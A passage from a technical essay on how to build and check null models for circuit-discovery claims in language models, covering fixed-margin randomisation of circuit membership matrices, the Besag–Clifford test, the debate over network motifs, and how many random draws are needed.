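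The flip rate was 73.2 percent across all the circuits and 67.7 percent for random edge sets of the same sizes, which suggests that explanations from circuit discovery are less stable than random ones.

However, the circuits ranged from ten to 10,000 edges, and large random sets nearly all touch the same components. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, most with over 400 edges each. Even the last MLP block, which has only 157 edges, gets about five of 1,000 random edges on average. More than 98 percent of random 1,000-edge sets therefore touch all 156 components, and these sets all yield the same statement. About 45 percent of the circuits had 1,000 edges or more, so their random counterparts all yielded the same statement.

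When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the order reversed, and discovered circuits had a lower flip rate (27.5 percent) than random ones (42.3 percent). The table gives the rates for some of the sizes.

| Edges | Number of circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
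| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Comparing circuits of the same size removes the distortion from pooling, but the null is still flawed for large circuits. Discovered circuits with 500 to 2,000 edges still appear less stable than random ones because the random sets touch nearly every component. The overall result comes mostly from the smallest circuits. Ten-edge circuits account for about 53 percent of the same-size pairs, and 10,000-edge circuits, where both flip rates are zero, account for another 36 percent.

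The null is also weak at ten edges, for the opposite reason. Fewer than one in 2,000 random ten-edge sets contains an unbroken path, so the random statements describe scattered edges. For large circuits, a fairer null would draw random sets that also touch as many components as the discovered circuit.

### When other circuits perform just as well

Eight of Rai and Ganguly's 200 random sets matched their candidate, which they attribute to redundancy in the network. The three second-layer heads in their circuit have very similar average outputs, with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.95, so a set without one of them may perform nearly as well.

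A low p-value doesn't rule out other circuits that work as well as the candidate, even if no random draw matches it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that computed it perfectly. The network has 18 connections, which give 262,144 possible subsets. If only those 85 work, a random subset has a 0.03 percent chance of being perfect. Each of the 85 would then have a p-value of about 0.0003 against random subsets, even though 84 others work equally well.

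Méloux and colleagues also interpreted each circuit's neurons as logic gates and counted every consistent interpretation separately. The median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The count fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, so results from these tiny networks may overstate the problem for models that perform many tasks.

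A language model can have more than one circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, though this is more than the roughly 46 expected for two uniformly random sets of the same sizes.

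Random draws would almost certainly miss the second circuit. If none of 100 random circuits matches a candidate, the true share of equally good circuits is probably below 3 percent. But GPT-2 small has more than $10^{2{,}100}$ sets of 1,158 edges, so even a tiny share could include an enormous number of alternatives. A targeted search like Chen and colleagues' is a much better way to look for them.

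Their results also complicate Shi and colleagues' ideal that a random circuit containing the candidate should perform about as well as the candidate. Removing the first circuit left 93 percent of the second one's edges in place, but the remaining network chose the right name only 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The 96 shared edges may be essential to the second circuit, or the many other edges in the remaining network may interfere with it.

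A candidate circuit can also contain alternative circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to the answer Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a question about the first step made three small language models favour Simba over Scar. Replacing the selected neurons' activations changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, while doing the same with layer-matched random neurons never changed it.

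Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. The comparison with random neurons did not detect this, because it tested only the full group of 12.

Circuits with the same accuracy may still behave differently. Mahale found that discovered circuits tended to fail on different prompts, although Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuit discovery picks from a class of interchangeable circuits. Mahale's circuits agreed on which prompts they got right almost exactly as often as their accuracy alone would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance). Many had only ten edges and were barely better than guessing, so low agreement is unsurprising for them. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95 percent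 of the time. A null based on average accuracy would miss these differences, so researchers testing whether two circuits are interchangeable should compare their answers prompt by prompt.

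## How can a whole set of overlapping circuits be randomised together?

Some heads appear in almost every circuit a researcher finds. If the researcher replaces each circuit with an independent random draw of heads, the random circuits include these heads less often and so overlap less than the real ones, even if the real ones have nothing else in common. A fixed-margin null avoids this by randomising all the circuits together while keeping each circuit's size and the number of circuits each head appears in.

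The null shuffles the membership matrix (circuits as rows, heads as columns) and fixes its margins, which are the row and column totals.

### Three circuits, fifteen matrices

Take three circuits over five heads, A = {1,2,3}, B = {1,4,5} and C = {1,2,4}.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
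| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Circuits using the head | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

There are 1,000 ways to choose three circuits of three heads each, but only 15 of them have these column totals. Head 1 has to be in every circuit. Heads 2 and 4 are each missing from one circuit, either the same one or two different ones.

- If the same circuit lacks both, it must contain heads 3 and 5. Any of the three circuits can be the one, so this gives 3 matrices.
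- If different circuits lack them, each of those two circuits has one free place, and heads 3 and 5 fill the places in either order. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 matrices.

The table compares the overlap of A and B in the 15 matrices with the two-set hypergeometric null, which ignores circuit C.

| Heads shared by A and B | Matrices | Fixed margins | Hypergeometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 40% | 30% |
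| 2 | 8 | 53% | 60% |
| 3 | 1 | 7% | 10% |

The real A and B share only head 1. A test for unusually low overlap therefore has a p-value of 6/15, or 0.4.

Fixing the column totals controls for any property that makes a head more likely to appear in the circuits for all tasks, such as large outputs, even if that property is not measured. This is the main advantage over size-matched shuffles.

### Swaps, and why failed ones count

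Real sets of circuits have too many possible matrices to list, so programs sample them with a random walk. Each step picks two circuits and two heads. If one circuit contains only the first of these heads and the other contains only the second, the program swaps them.

For example, A contains head 3 but not head 4, and C contains head 4 but not head 3. Swapping these two heads gives A = {1,2,4} and C = {1,2,3}. All the totals stay the same, but A and B now share heads 1 and 4. Head 1 can never move, because A, B and C all contain it and a circuit can only receive a head that it lacks.

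Fout, Fosdick and Hitt (2020) review the history of this algorithm in *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices*. Brualdi proved that swaps can reach every matrix with the same margins. Kannan and colleagues proved that the procedure samples all of these matrices equally often if the program counts a failed swap as a step and records the old matrix again.

Ignoring failed swaps biases the sampling, as the small example shows. There are 30 ways to pick two circuits and two heads, and only six of them allow a swap in the original matrix. Of the 15 matrices, twelve allow six swaps and three allow eight, for a total of 96. A program that ignores failures and always makes one of the available swaps visits each matrix in proportion to its number of swaps. The only matrix in which A and B share three heads allows eight, so it comes up 8/96 of the time, or 8.3 percent, instead of the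 6.7 percent expected if all 15 were equally likely.

If failed swap attempts count as steps, the probability of moving from one matrix to a neighbouring one is 1/30 in both directions, and the procedure visits each matrix equally often in the long run. According to Fout and colleagues, an early version by the ecologists Gotelli and Entsminger chose only among available swaps, so it didn't sample uniformly.

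Attempted swaps very often fail. The table of Darwin's finches, a standard test case with 13 species and 17 islands, has 10,608 combinations of two rows and two columns. *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (2019) notes that only about 3 percent of them allow a swap. For the two GPT-2 Medium circuits that Merullo and colleagues compared, which have four and three unshared heads, only 12 of the 73,536 pairs of heads allow a swap.

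The curveball algorithm, which Strona and colleagues named after the trading of baseball cards, is faster.

1. Pick two circuits at random and set aside the heads they share.
2. Pool the heads that only one of them contains.
3. Deal the pool back at random, so that each circuit returns to its original size.

For A and B, the pool is {2,3,4,5}. There are six ways to assign two of these heads to each circuit, and one trade can produce any of them. Curveball also samples uniformly.

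### An exact test without proof of mixing

A chain of swaps starts at the observed matrix, so the early matrices resemble it. Researchers usually run the chain for a long time and hope that it has mixed, meaning that the current matrix no longer depends on the starting one. For most real matrices, nobody knows how long that takes.

Besag and Clifford showed in 1989 that a test can be valid without mixing. Their parallel method is simple to apply to circuits.

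1. Start at the observed matrix and attempt $L$ swaps. Call the result the hub.
2. Return to the hub $M$ times, and each time attempt $L$ new swaps to get a random matrix.
3. Compare the observed statistic with the $M$ random ones and compute the p-value with the usual added 1.

Howes (2023) gives the proof in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*. Under the null hypothesis, the observed matrix is a uniform draw from all matrices with its margins. Swaps are equally likely in both directions, so a walk from the observed matrix to the hub is as likely as the same walk in reverse. Given the hub, the observed matrix and the random ones are therefore independent draws from the same distribution. This makes them exchangeable, so the observed matrix is equally likely to have any rank among them.

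The p-value that Ramdas and colleagues proposed for arbitrary sets of permutations works in much the same way, because undoing the extra permutation $\sigma_0$ takes the data to a hub.

A program that runs one chain away from the observed matrix lacks this guarantee, because the observed matrix is always at one end of the chain. Howes notes that the false-positive rate can then be of the order of $\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about 10 percent for a 1 percent test. Besag and Clifford's serial method solves this by placing the observed matrix at a random position in the chain and running the chain in both directions from it. Its random matrices are on average $(M+2)L/3$ steps from the observed one, compared with $2L$ in the parallel method. The parallel method can make up the difference by using a larger $L$ and running on many processors.

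Poor mixing reduces the test's power but does not make it invalid. Suppose the statistic is normally distributed, a real effect shifts it by two standard deviations, and its values $L$ steps apart still have a correlation of 0.9. By Howes's formula for this case, a one-sided 5 percent test would detect the effect about 22 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for independent draws.

Slow mixing also changes what a small p-value means. Howes simulated a distribution on the numbers 1 to 100 with peaks at 25 and 75. The chain moved at most one place at a time, so it rarely crossed from one peak to the other. An ordinary test for large values never rejected a number below 50, but the parallel method rejected about as often below 50 as above, because 40 is large compared with the rest of the lower peak. Both tests had a false-positive rate under 5 percent. If a chain of circuits mixes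 slowly, a small p-value shows only that the observed matrix is unusual among those a few swaps away.

### Birds on islands

The method comes from a dispute in ecology. In 1975 Jared Diamond proposed rules for which bird species can live together on islands near New Guinea. One rule was that some pairs of species never share an island. Connor and Simberloff replied that the combinations might be no different from chance. They compared the real table of which species live on which islands with random tables that kept the same number of species on each island and the same number of islands for each species. In the random tables, each species could appear only on islands similar in size to those where it actually lives.

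Diamond objected that the null ignored factors such as competition for the same resources and differences in how well birds spread. Ecologists argued for years about which constraints were appropriate, which statistic to use and how to interpret a rejection of the null. The same three questions arise for circuits, with heads in place of species and circuits in place of islands.

### The dispute over network motifs

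The same swap can rewire a network. If neuron $u$ connects to $v$, and $x$ to $y$, the swap replaces these connections with $u \to y$ and $x \to v$. Every neuron keeps its degrees, meaning its numbers of incoming and outgoing connections.

Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, used such random networks to look for motifs, small wiring patterns that are more common than chance predicts. For example, they compared the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with 252 neurons and 509 connections, to 1,000 randomised versions.

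| Pattern | Count in the worm | Randomised networks (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward loop (X connects to Y and Z, and Y to Z) | 125 | 90 ± 10 |
| Bi-fan (X and Y both connect to Z and W) | 127 | 55 ± 13 |
| Bi-parallel (X connects to Y and Z, which both connect to W) | 227 | 35 ± 10 |

For the four-neuron patterns, the null also preserved the counts of all three-neuron patterns. The study suggested that motifs are basic building blocks, and that the feed-forward loop may help a network ignore brief fluctuations in its input.

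Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that the null ignored where the neurons are. Neighbouring neurons are more likely to connect, but swaps join neurons regardless of distance. They placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance. Nothing in this network favoured any pattern for its function, yet compared with 2,000 randomised versions, it had significantly more of all three patterns in the table.

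Their example proves that motifs can be significant without selection for a function, but it was not designed as a realistic model of the worm and doesn't establish that distance explains the worm's motifs. They report only that each pattern's count was more than two standard deviations above its random average, whereas the worm's bi-parallel count was about 20 standard deviations above. Itzkovitz and Alon (2004), in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, later concluded that geometry alone does not account for the motifs in neuronal networks. Simberloff, from the dispute about birds, later wrote a review with two of the critics, *Network motifs and their origins* (Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup, 2019).

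The same objection applies to circuits in transformers. If attribution methods tend to select edges between nearby layers, feed-forward loops will be common whatever the circuits compute, and these loops will look significant against a null that preserves only degrees.

An apparent effect can also disappear when the null preserves degrees. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), artificial networks wired like a real nervous system seemed to do better than networks with simple random wiring. The advantage disappeared when they were compared with five rewired networks that had the same degrees, each trained with three random seeds.

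### Constraints for a transformer

A swap that ignores layers can replace an early head in a circuit with a late one. It can also replace an MLP block with a head, which matters because MLP blocks dominate the shared cores that Li and Subramani found. Fixing each circuit's total separately for every layer and component type prevents both. The membership matrix then splits into smaller matrices, one per layer and type, and ordinary swaps can randomise each of them. Brualdi's theorem applies to each smaller matrix, so the chain can still reach every permitted arrangement.

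Rewiring the edges within a circuit requires another constraint. Information in a transformer only moves forward, so the program must reject any swap that creates an edge from a later component to an earlier one. Forbidding some cells of a matrix can prevent swaps from reaching every permitted matrix, but Fout and colleagues proved that swaps still reach them all if the forbidden cells form a staircase once the rows and columns are suitably ordered. Their example is a citation network, in which papers can't cite later papers. Ordering a transformer's components by depth gives the same structure.

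Other patterns of forbidden cells can disconnect the chain. Suppose three circuits, A, B and C, each contain a different one of three heads, but A may not contain head 1, B may not contain head 2 and C may not contain head 3. Only two arrangements are possible.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 1 |
| Second arrangement | Head 3 | Head 1 | Head 2 |

Any swap between two circuits gives at least one of them its forbidden head, so the chain can't get from one arrangement to the other. Even when the chain stays connected, forbidden cells can slow it down. In a five-by-five example from Fout and colleagues, it took six swaps to get between two matrices that would normally be at most two swaps apart.

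The requirement that every edge lie on a path from input to output causes trouble too. Suppose circuit A consists of the path input → $a$ → output, and circuit B of the path input → $b$ → output. Exchanging any single edge breaks both paths, so every swap fails. But if the circuits exchange both edges at once, the result is valid. A curveball trade does this one time in six. For circuits with hundreds of edges, a random trade will rarely leave every edge on a path, and it may be better to trade whole paths. (Path sampling, as Shi and colleagues use it, guarantees complete paths but doesn't preserve how many circuits use each edge.)

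Besag and Clifford's test remains valid when the chain is disconnected, but it compares the observed matrix only with those the chain can reach. In the two-path example the chain can reach no others, so the p-value is always 1.

A softer option is to give each cell a weight $w_{ij}$ for how plausible it is that circuit $i$ contains component $j$. Suppose circuit $i$ has component $j$ and circuit $i'$ has component $j'$. Fout and colleagues' algorithm exchanges them with probability

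$$\frac{w_{i'j}\,w_{ij'}}{w_{ij}\,w_{i'j'} + w_{i'j}\,w_{ij'}}$$

A researcher could use this to make components in a circuit's usual layers more likely without excluding others. If the weights depend only on the component, they cancel and the probability is always one half. Weighting heads by output size therefore has no effect, because the column totals already account for it.

### Margins that hold only on average

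Maximum-entropy ensembles relax the margins instead. They are as random as possible while matching the row and column totals on average. For a membership matrix, each cell is then an independent draw with

$$P(B_{ij} = 1) = \frac{e^{\beta_i - \gamma_j}}{1 + e^{\beta_i - \gamma_j}}$$

where $\beta_i$ is higher for larger circuits and $\gamma_j$ is lower for more popular heads. In psychology this is the Rasch model of test results, with $\beta_i$ as a person's ability and $\gamma_j$ as a question's difficulty.

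Drawing each cell independently requires no Markov chain, so connectivity and mixing are not concerns. A simpler formula, the Chung–Lu model, sets each cell's probability to the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. It fails for a head that every circuit uses, because the result exceeds 1 for any circuit of above-average size.

With few circuits, the soft ensemble can differ a lot from the exact one. In the example with five heads, the probabilities of inclusion are 1 for head 1, 2/3 for heads 2 and 4, and 1/3 for heads 3 and 5. The expected overlap between A and B is the sum of the squared probabilities, or 2.11 heads, compared with an average of 1.67 across the 15 matrices. A circuit drawn from the soft ensemble has exactly three heads only 41 percent of the time.

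Expected overlap is higher under the soft ensemble because a head that belongs to two of the real circuits is sometimes assigned to all three. Real circuits may then appear to overlap less than expected by chance when they don't. This bias shrinks as the number of circuits grows.

The two ensembles are closely related because all matrices in the soft ensemble with the observed margins are equally likely, whatever the values of $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_j$. Fixing the margins therefore lets us test the Rasch model without estimating its parameters, as Howes explains.

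### When nothing is left to test

Each added constraint rules out another explanation, but also leaves fewer random matrices to compare with the original. Suppose heads 1 to 3 in the example are in one layer and heads 4 and 5 are in the next. If the null also fixes the number of heads each circuit has in each layer, only the original matrix remains, and the p-value is 1.

Some statistics can't vary even when there are many matrices. If $c_j$ circuits contain head $j$, that head contributes $c_j(c_j-1)/2$ shared memberships, so the total overlap over all pairs of circuits is

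$$\sum_{i<i'} |S_i \cap S_{i'}| = \sum_j \frac{c_j(c_j-1)}{2}$$

where $S_i$ is the set of heads in circuit $i$. The right-hand side depends only on the column totals. In the example it is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 for every one of the 15 matrices. A fixed-margin null therefore can't test whether a set of circuits overlaps more than chance on average. With only two circuits it can't test overlap at all. The two circuits from Merullo and colleagues have 35 arrangements with the same margins, and they share 25 heads in every one.

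The null can test how the overlap is distributed, for instance whether circuits for similar tasks share more heads with each other than with the other circuits.

The same limit appears in *People, Places & Things* (2026), which rewired networks of researchers, funders and publications while preserving every node's degrees for each type of edge. One pattern it counted was a publication or patent with at least three authors or inventors. That count depends only on the degrees, so it was the same in every random network.

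A null that reproduces the observed result can still be informative. *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis* (2026) measured how long a random walk on the wiring of a male fruit fly's nervous system stays trapped in one region. Its measure was an eigenvalue that is close to 1 when trapping is strong, and it was 0.945 for the real network.

| What the random networks preserve, besides each neuron's outgoing connections and number of incoming ones | Eigenvalue |
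|---|---|
| Nothing more | about 0.15 |
| Number of connections between broad classes of neuron | 0.928 |
| Number of connections between cell types | 0.945 |

The counts between cell types are thus enough to explain the trapping, without information about which individual neurons connect. The strictest null alone would have given a non-significant result, but the sequence of nulls shows where the effect comes from.

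The null also removes a known explanation when a column is full, meaning that every circuit contains that component. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), every circuit contained every MLP block, so a fixed-margin null would never move those blocks. The study removed the shared network by hand, which cut the circuits to half their size or less. The same pairs of circuits still overlapped most.

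Fixed margins also don't repair the earlier comparison of scores between two families of 20 circuits, where six heads belonged to every arithmetic circuit and six others to every language circuit. Random matrices spread these twelve core heads over both families, so the difference between the family averages has a standard deviation of about 0.84, compared with 3.52 for the real families. A 5 percent test still rejects about two times in three because the core heads are actually grouped by family. This grouping violates the null even if the families don't differ in score, so fixed margins are better suited to testing membership than performance.

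### Use in circuit research

No circuit study appears to have randomised a membership matrix with both margins fixed. Sheng and Fu used uniform and score-weighted baselines, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* used hypergeometric and within-layer nulls.

The nearest use in language models is by Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*. They joined attention heads with the most similar activations and measured the resulting graph's small-world index. This index is high if heads form tight clusters but any two are only a few steps apart. It divides the graph's clustering and efficiency by their averages in rewired graphs with the same degrees. Models with a higher index did better on reasoning problems, and so did later training checkpoints of one model.

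Degree-preserving rewiring is a questionable baseline for a similarity graph. If head A resembles B and B resembles C, then A tends to resemble C, so similarity graphs are clustered by construction, and rewiring destroys that clustering. *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters* (Hosseini and Kesler, 2013) showed the problem in networks of correlated brain regions. The choice of null affected the estimated difference between healthy people and leukaemia survivors, and in dense networks it affected the direction of that difference. Comparisons between language models could depend on the null in the same way.

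*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares what models of cells have learned with 999 rewired versions of a gene network, which is a biological network rather than a circuit in the model. One of the shuffles in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) rearranges the non-zero weights on each neuron's connections to the next layer. This preserves each sending neuron's total but not each receiving neuron's, so it fixes only one margin.

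A fixed-margin test would suit the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted, 15 per model across five word-frequency ranges. The statistic could be the average overlap between circuits in the same range minus the average overlap between circuits in different ranges. Randomisation would leave edges shared by all 15 circuits in place and move edges shared by nearly all of them very little. A small p-value would therefore mean that circuits from the same range share more of the less common edges than the popularity of those edges predicts.

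## How can a null be checked before it is trusted?

Researchers can't tell from a p-value alone whether its null ensemble was sound. The random cases may have lost a property they should have kept, or they may nearly all be the same. The test may also reject true null hypotheses too often, or miss real effects. Researchers can check for each of these faults, and some of the checks need no extra runs of the model.

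### Comparing the draws with the real case

For every draw, the program should check that the quantities the null fixes, such as the number of heads per layer, match the observed ones. It should also record quantities the null leaves free, such as smoothness or the number of unbroken paths. If the observed value of a free quantity lies far outside the range of the draws, that quantity might explain a small p-value.

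*PhysSAE* (2026) looked for physical concepts in the activations of networks trained to solve differential equations. Shuffling a concept's values over space and time destroyed its smoothness, so every concept scored more than five standard deviations above its shuffled versions. The study therefore ran the same analysis on five untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations. Both kinds of network also compute smooth functions, so they make a fairer comparison.

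A subtler mismatch occurs in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026). Xu looked for circuits by grouping heads that focus sharply on the same prompts. One of the models, OLMoE, sends each input to a few of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Xu sorted 2,000 prompts into four groups by the experts they used, clustered the heads separately for each group, and scored how well the clusters matched a known classification of the heads (0 means no better than chance, 1 a perfect match). The best group scored 0.191. For the null, Xu randomly split the prompts into four groups ten times and kept the best score from each split.

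The random groups had about 500 prompts each, but the group that scored 0.191 had 637. More prompts make the clustering more precise, so group size could explain some of the difference. Shuffling the real group labels over the prompts would have kept the group sizes the same.

Xu then removed candidate groups of heads and compared the damage with that from removing five random sets. The general protocol draws these sets from anywhere else in the model, though the two tests on synthetic text drew them from the same layers as the candidate. In a test on natural text with OLMo 1B, all ten candidate heads were in the first two of 16 layers. A uniform draw of ten other heads would include only about one from those layers, so the comparison may partly measure how much early layers matter.

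### Counting distinct outcomes

Ten thousand draws are of little use if they produce only a few different results. Mahale's flip rate $F$, the probability that two circuits yield different statements, can be used to check for this, since $1/(1-F)$ is the effective number of equally common outcomes. For Mahale's random circuits, this number was 3.7 with ten edges, 1.2 with 500, and exactly 1 with 1,000, where the null had become degenerate.

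Repeated draws also make the standard p-value formula conservative, though usually only slightly. Hemerik and Goeman show that the formula is exact only if the draws are effectively distinct from each other and from the observed arrangement. Phipson and Smyth calculate that with 1,000 possible values of the statistic, it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2 percent. When there are few arrangements, going through them all is simpler.

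A null ensemble can also have a very small spread, which inflates any result expressed in standard deviations, as two of Xu's tests on OLMo 1B show.

| Text | Heads removed | Rise in loss, candidate | Rise in loss, five random sets (mean ± SD) | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5 | 1.85 | 0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 |
| Natural | 10 | 1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36 |

The candidate did more damage in the synthetic test, but its score is 20 times lower because the random sets varied more. Xu notes that the score of 36 reflects the tight controls as much as the size of the effect. Five values also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If they come from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The two results are equally strong by rank, because neither candidate was matched by any of its five random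 sets, which gives both a p-value of 1/6.

### Running the test where nothing is going on

The next check is to run the whole procedure many times on data for which the null hypothesis is true. About 5 percent of the p-values should be at or below 0.05, and about 1 percent at or below 0.01. Bayer and Spergel did this with 1,000 simulated experiments at each of two sample sizes, and plotted the share of rejections against the nominal level. A correct 5 percent test should reject the null in roughly 3.6 to 6.4 percent of 1,000 runs.

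The null data need to come from outside the null ensemble. If a researcher picks one random circuit from that ensemble, treats it as the candidate, and ranks it among the others, its rank is uniform by construction, so this exercise can reveal programming errors but not false assumptions.

There are several better sources:

- **Simulated scores.** Keep the real membership matrix, give the components random values that don't favour any family, and add up each circuit's score. For the two families of 20 circuits with six-head cores, about 710 of 1,000 simulated datasets would give a p-value below 0.05, which exposes the fault without running a model.
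- **Split prompts.** Divide one task's prompts at random into two sets and treat them as two tasks. Any difference between the resulting circuits is noise.
- **Randomised networks.** Run the full search on networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes. This suits claims about what training contributed.

### Planting a known effect

Bayer and Spergel warn that two tests with the same false-positive rate may differ in power. To measure power, a researcher can add an effect of known size and count how often the test detects it. In *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* (2016), Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues ran simulations without a signal to measure error rates, then added a signal just strong enough for a power of about 50 percent. At that level, a method's power can be noticeably higher or lower than another's.

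Simple arithmetic gives the power of some circuit tests. Suppose two circuits in GPT-2 small each have one head in each of the 12 layers, and the null shuffles heads within layers. Unrelated circuits share one head on average, and a test at the 5 percent level needs at least four shared heads to reject the null. The table shows the power when the circuits share a given number of heads by design and the rest are chosen at random.

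| Heads shared by design | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 100% |

A non-significant result here would be weak evidence against two or three deliberately shared heads.

Testing the circuit search as well requires a network whose true circuit is known. Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformers, provides such networks, but most of their weights are zero, unlike those of trained models. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small trained transformers that are more realistic than Tracr's.

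1. Assign each part of a known circuit to a component of a new transformer.
2. Replace the activations of a circuit part with those from another prompt, in both the known circuit and the transformer, and train the transformer to give the same output as the known circuit.
3. Replace the activations of components outside the circuit, and train the transformer to keep its output unchanged.

Without the third part, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output. Even with it, these components still had an effect when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero, an ablation that the training didn't use. A power check on these models should therefore replace activations with ones from other prompts.

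The models are of limited use for testing nulls. Most have at most four heads per layer. If a circuit has one head in each of two four-head layers, a within-layer shuffle has only 16 arrangements, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.063. Each model also performs only one task, so none contains overlapping circuits.

Circuit searches don't fully recover even these circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a similar model for IOI and measured how often a search ranks a true edge above a false one. The best method scored 0.81. Measuring each edge's effect exactly scored only 0.28, possibly because it takes so much compute that it was run on fewer prompts. Ranking edges at random should score 0.5 on average but scored 0.44. The study used three random seeds for its other random baselines, and if it used three here too, chance could easily explain the gap.

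*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that missed edges made up 72 to 81 percent of the errors of three methods on InterpBench. Missed edges reduce the power of overlap tests. If two searches each find a random 80 percent of the same circuit, their results have a Jaccard index of only 0.67.

A known circuit can also show that a statistic is badly chosen. Another test from Shi and colleagues counts how often a circuit does better than the full model. They couldn't apply it to their compiled networks because the true circuit and the model perform identically, so every comparison is a tie.

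### What too few draws cost

Xu reported that the score of 0.191 in OLMoE was 3.05 standard deviations above the mean of the random splits (mean 0.085, standard deviation 0.035). None of the ten splits reached 0.191, so the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is the lowest that ten splits can give.

The normal distribution isn't justified for converting 3.05 standard deviations to a p-value, because each value in the null ensemble is the best of four scores, and such maxima tend to have a long upper tail. It would give 0.001, while a Gumbel distribution, a common model for maxima, would give about 0.011. Allowing for the uncertainty in a mean and standard deviation estimated from ten values would raise the p-value further. The signal may well be real, but running another thousand splits would have been a better way to check than using any formula.

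Even a real signal wouldn't have shown that the heads form a useful circuit. When Xu removed the 22 heads found this way, the model's loss fell, and it fell more on prompts outside the group than on prompts inside it.

Using only a few random draws can also give a misleading picture of what is normal. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) studied induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. Xu screened for heads that attend to the token the model should copy, and compared removing them with removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. The main experiments used one random set of these other heads per condition. Xu later tried eight more random sets for one version of the control.

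| Model | Accuracy, intact | After removing the first random set | After removing eight others (mean, range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% (0.65–28.30%) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% (3.85–15.60%) |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% (0.75–1.95%) |

With one seed, removing random heads made Pythia nine times as accurate, and Xu could not identify the cause. In OLMo 1B, the choice of seed barely mattered.

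Xu recommends at least five seeds when a random set has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one adequate otherwise. But a single draw can't show how widely others would vary. If the first Pythia seed had landed near 4 percent, Xu could have stopped there under this rule. Removing the screened heads lowered accuracy to zero in Pythia and 0.05 percent in OLMo 1B. Both accuracies are lower than those for all nine random sets, so each result has a p-value of 1/10.

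Even with enough draws to produce a small p-value, chance can decide whether the estimated p-value falls below the threshold. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* defines resampling risk as the probability that the estimated and true p-values fall on different sides of the threshold. The true p-value is the one that an unlimited number of draws would give.

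| Draws | Smallest possible p-value | Chance that the estimate is above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 100% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 54% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 36% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 7% |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | under 0.001% |

When each draw requires running a model, a researcher can save time by stopping early in clear cases. Winkler and colleagues describe one rule in which sampling stops once $n$ random cases have matched the observed result, and the p-value is $n/j$, where $j$ is the number of cases drawn. With $n = 10$, a circuit with a true p-value of 0.5 needs about 20 draws, and one with a true p-value of 0.04 needs about 250. Stopping an ordinary test as soon as its p-value looks good is not valid, but *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) provides p-values that remain valid whenever the researcher stops, with similar power to a fixed number of draws.

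Winkler and colleagues also recommend fitting a curve to the upper tail of the null ensemble to estimate p-values below the usual minimum. They tested no fewer than 40 draws, and when the fit left out the observed case, they found too many false positives with fewer than about 1,000. Their results therefore don't support extrapolating from five or ten draws.

### A complete procedure for GPT-2 small

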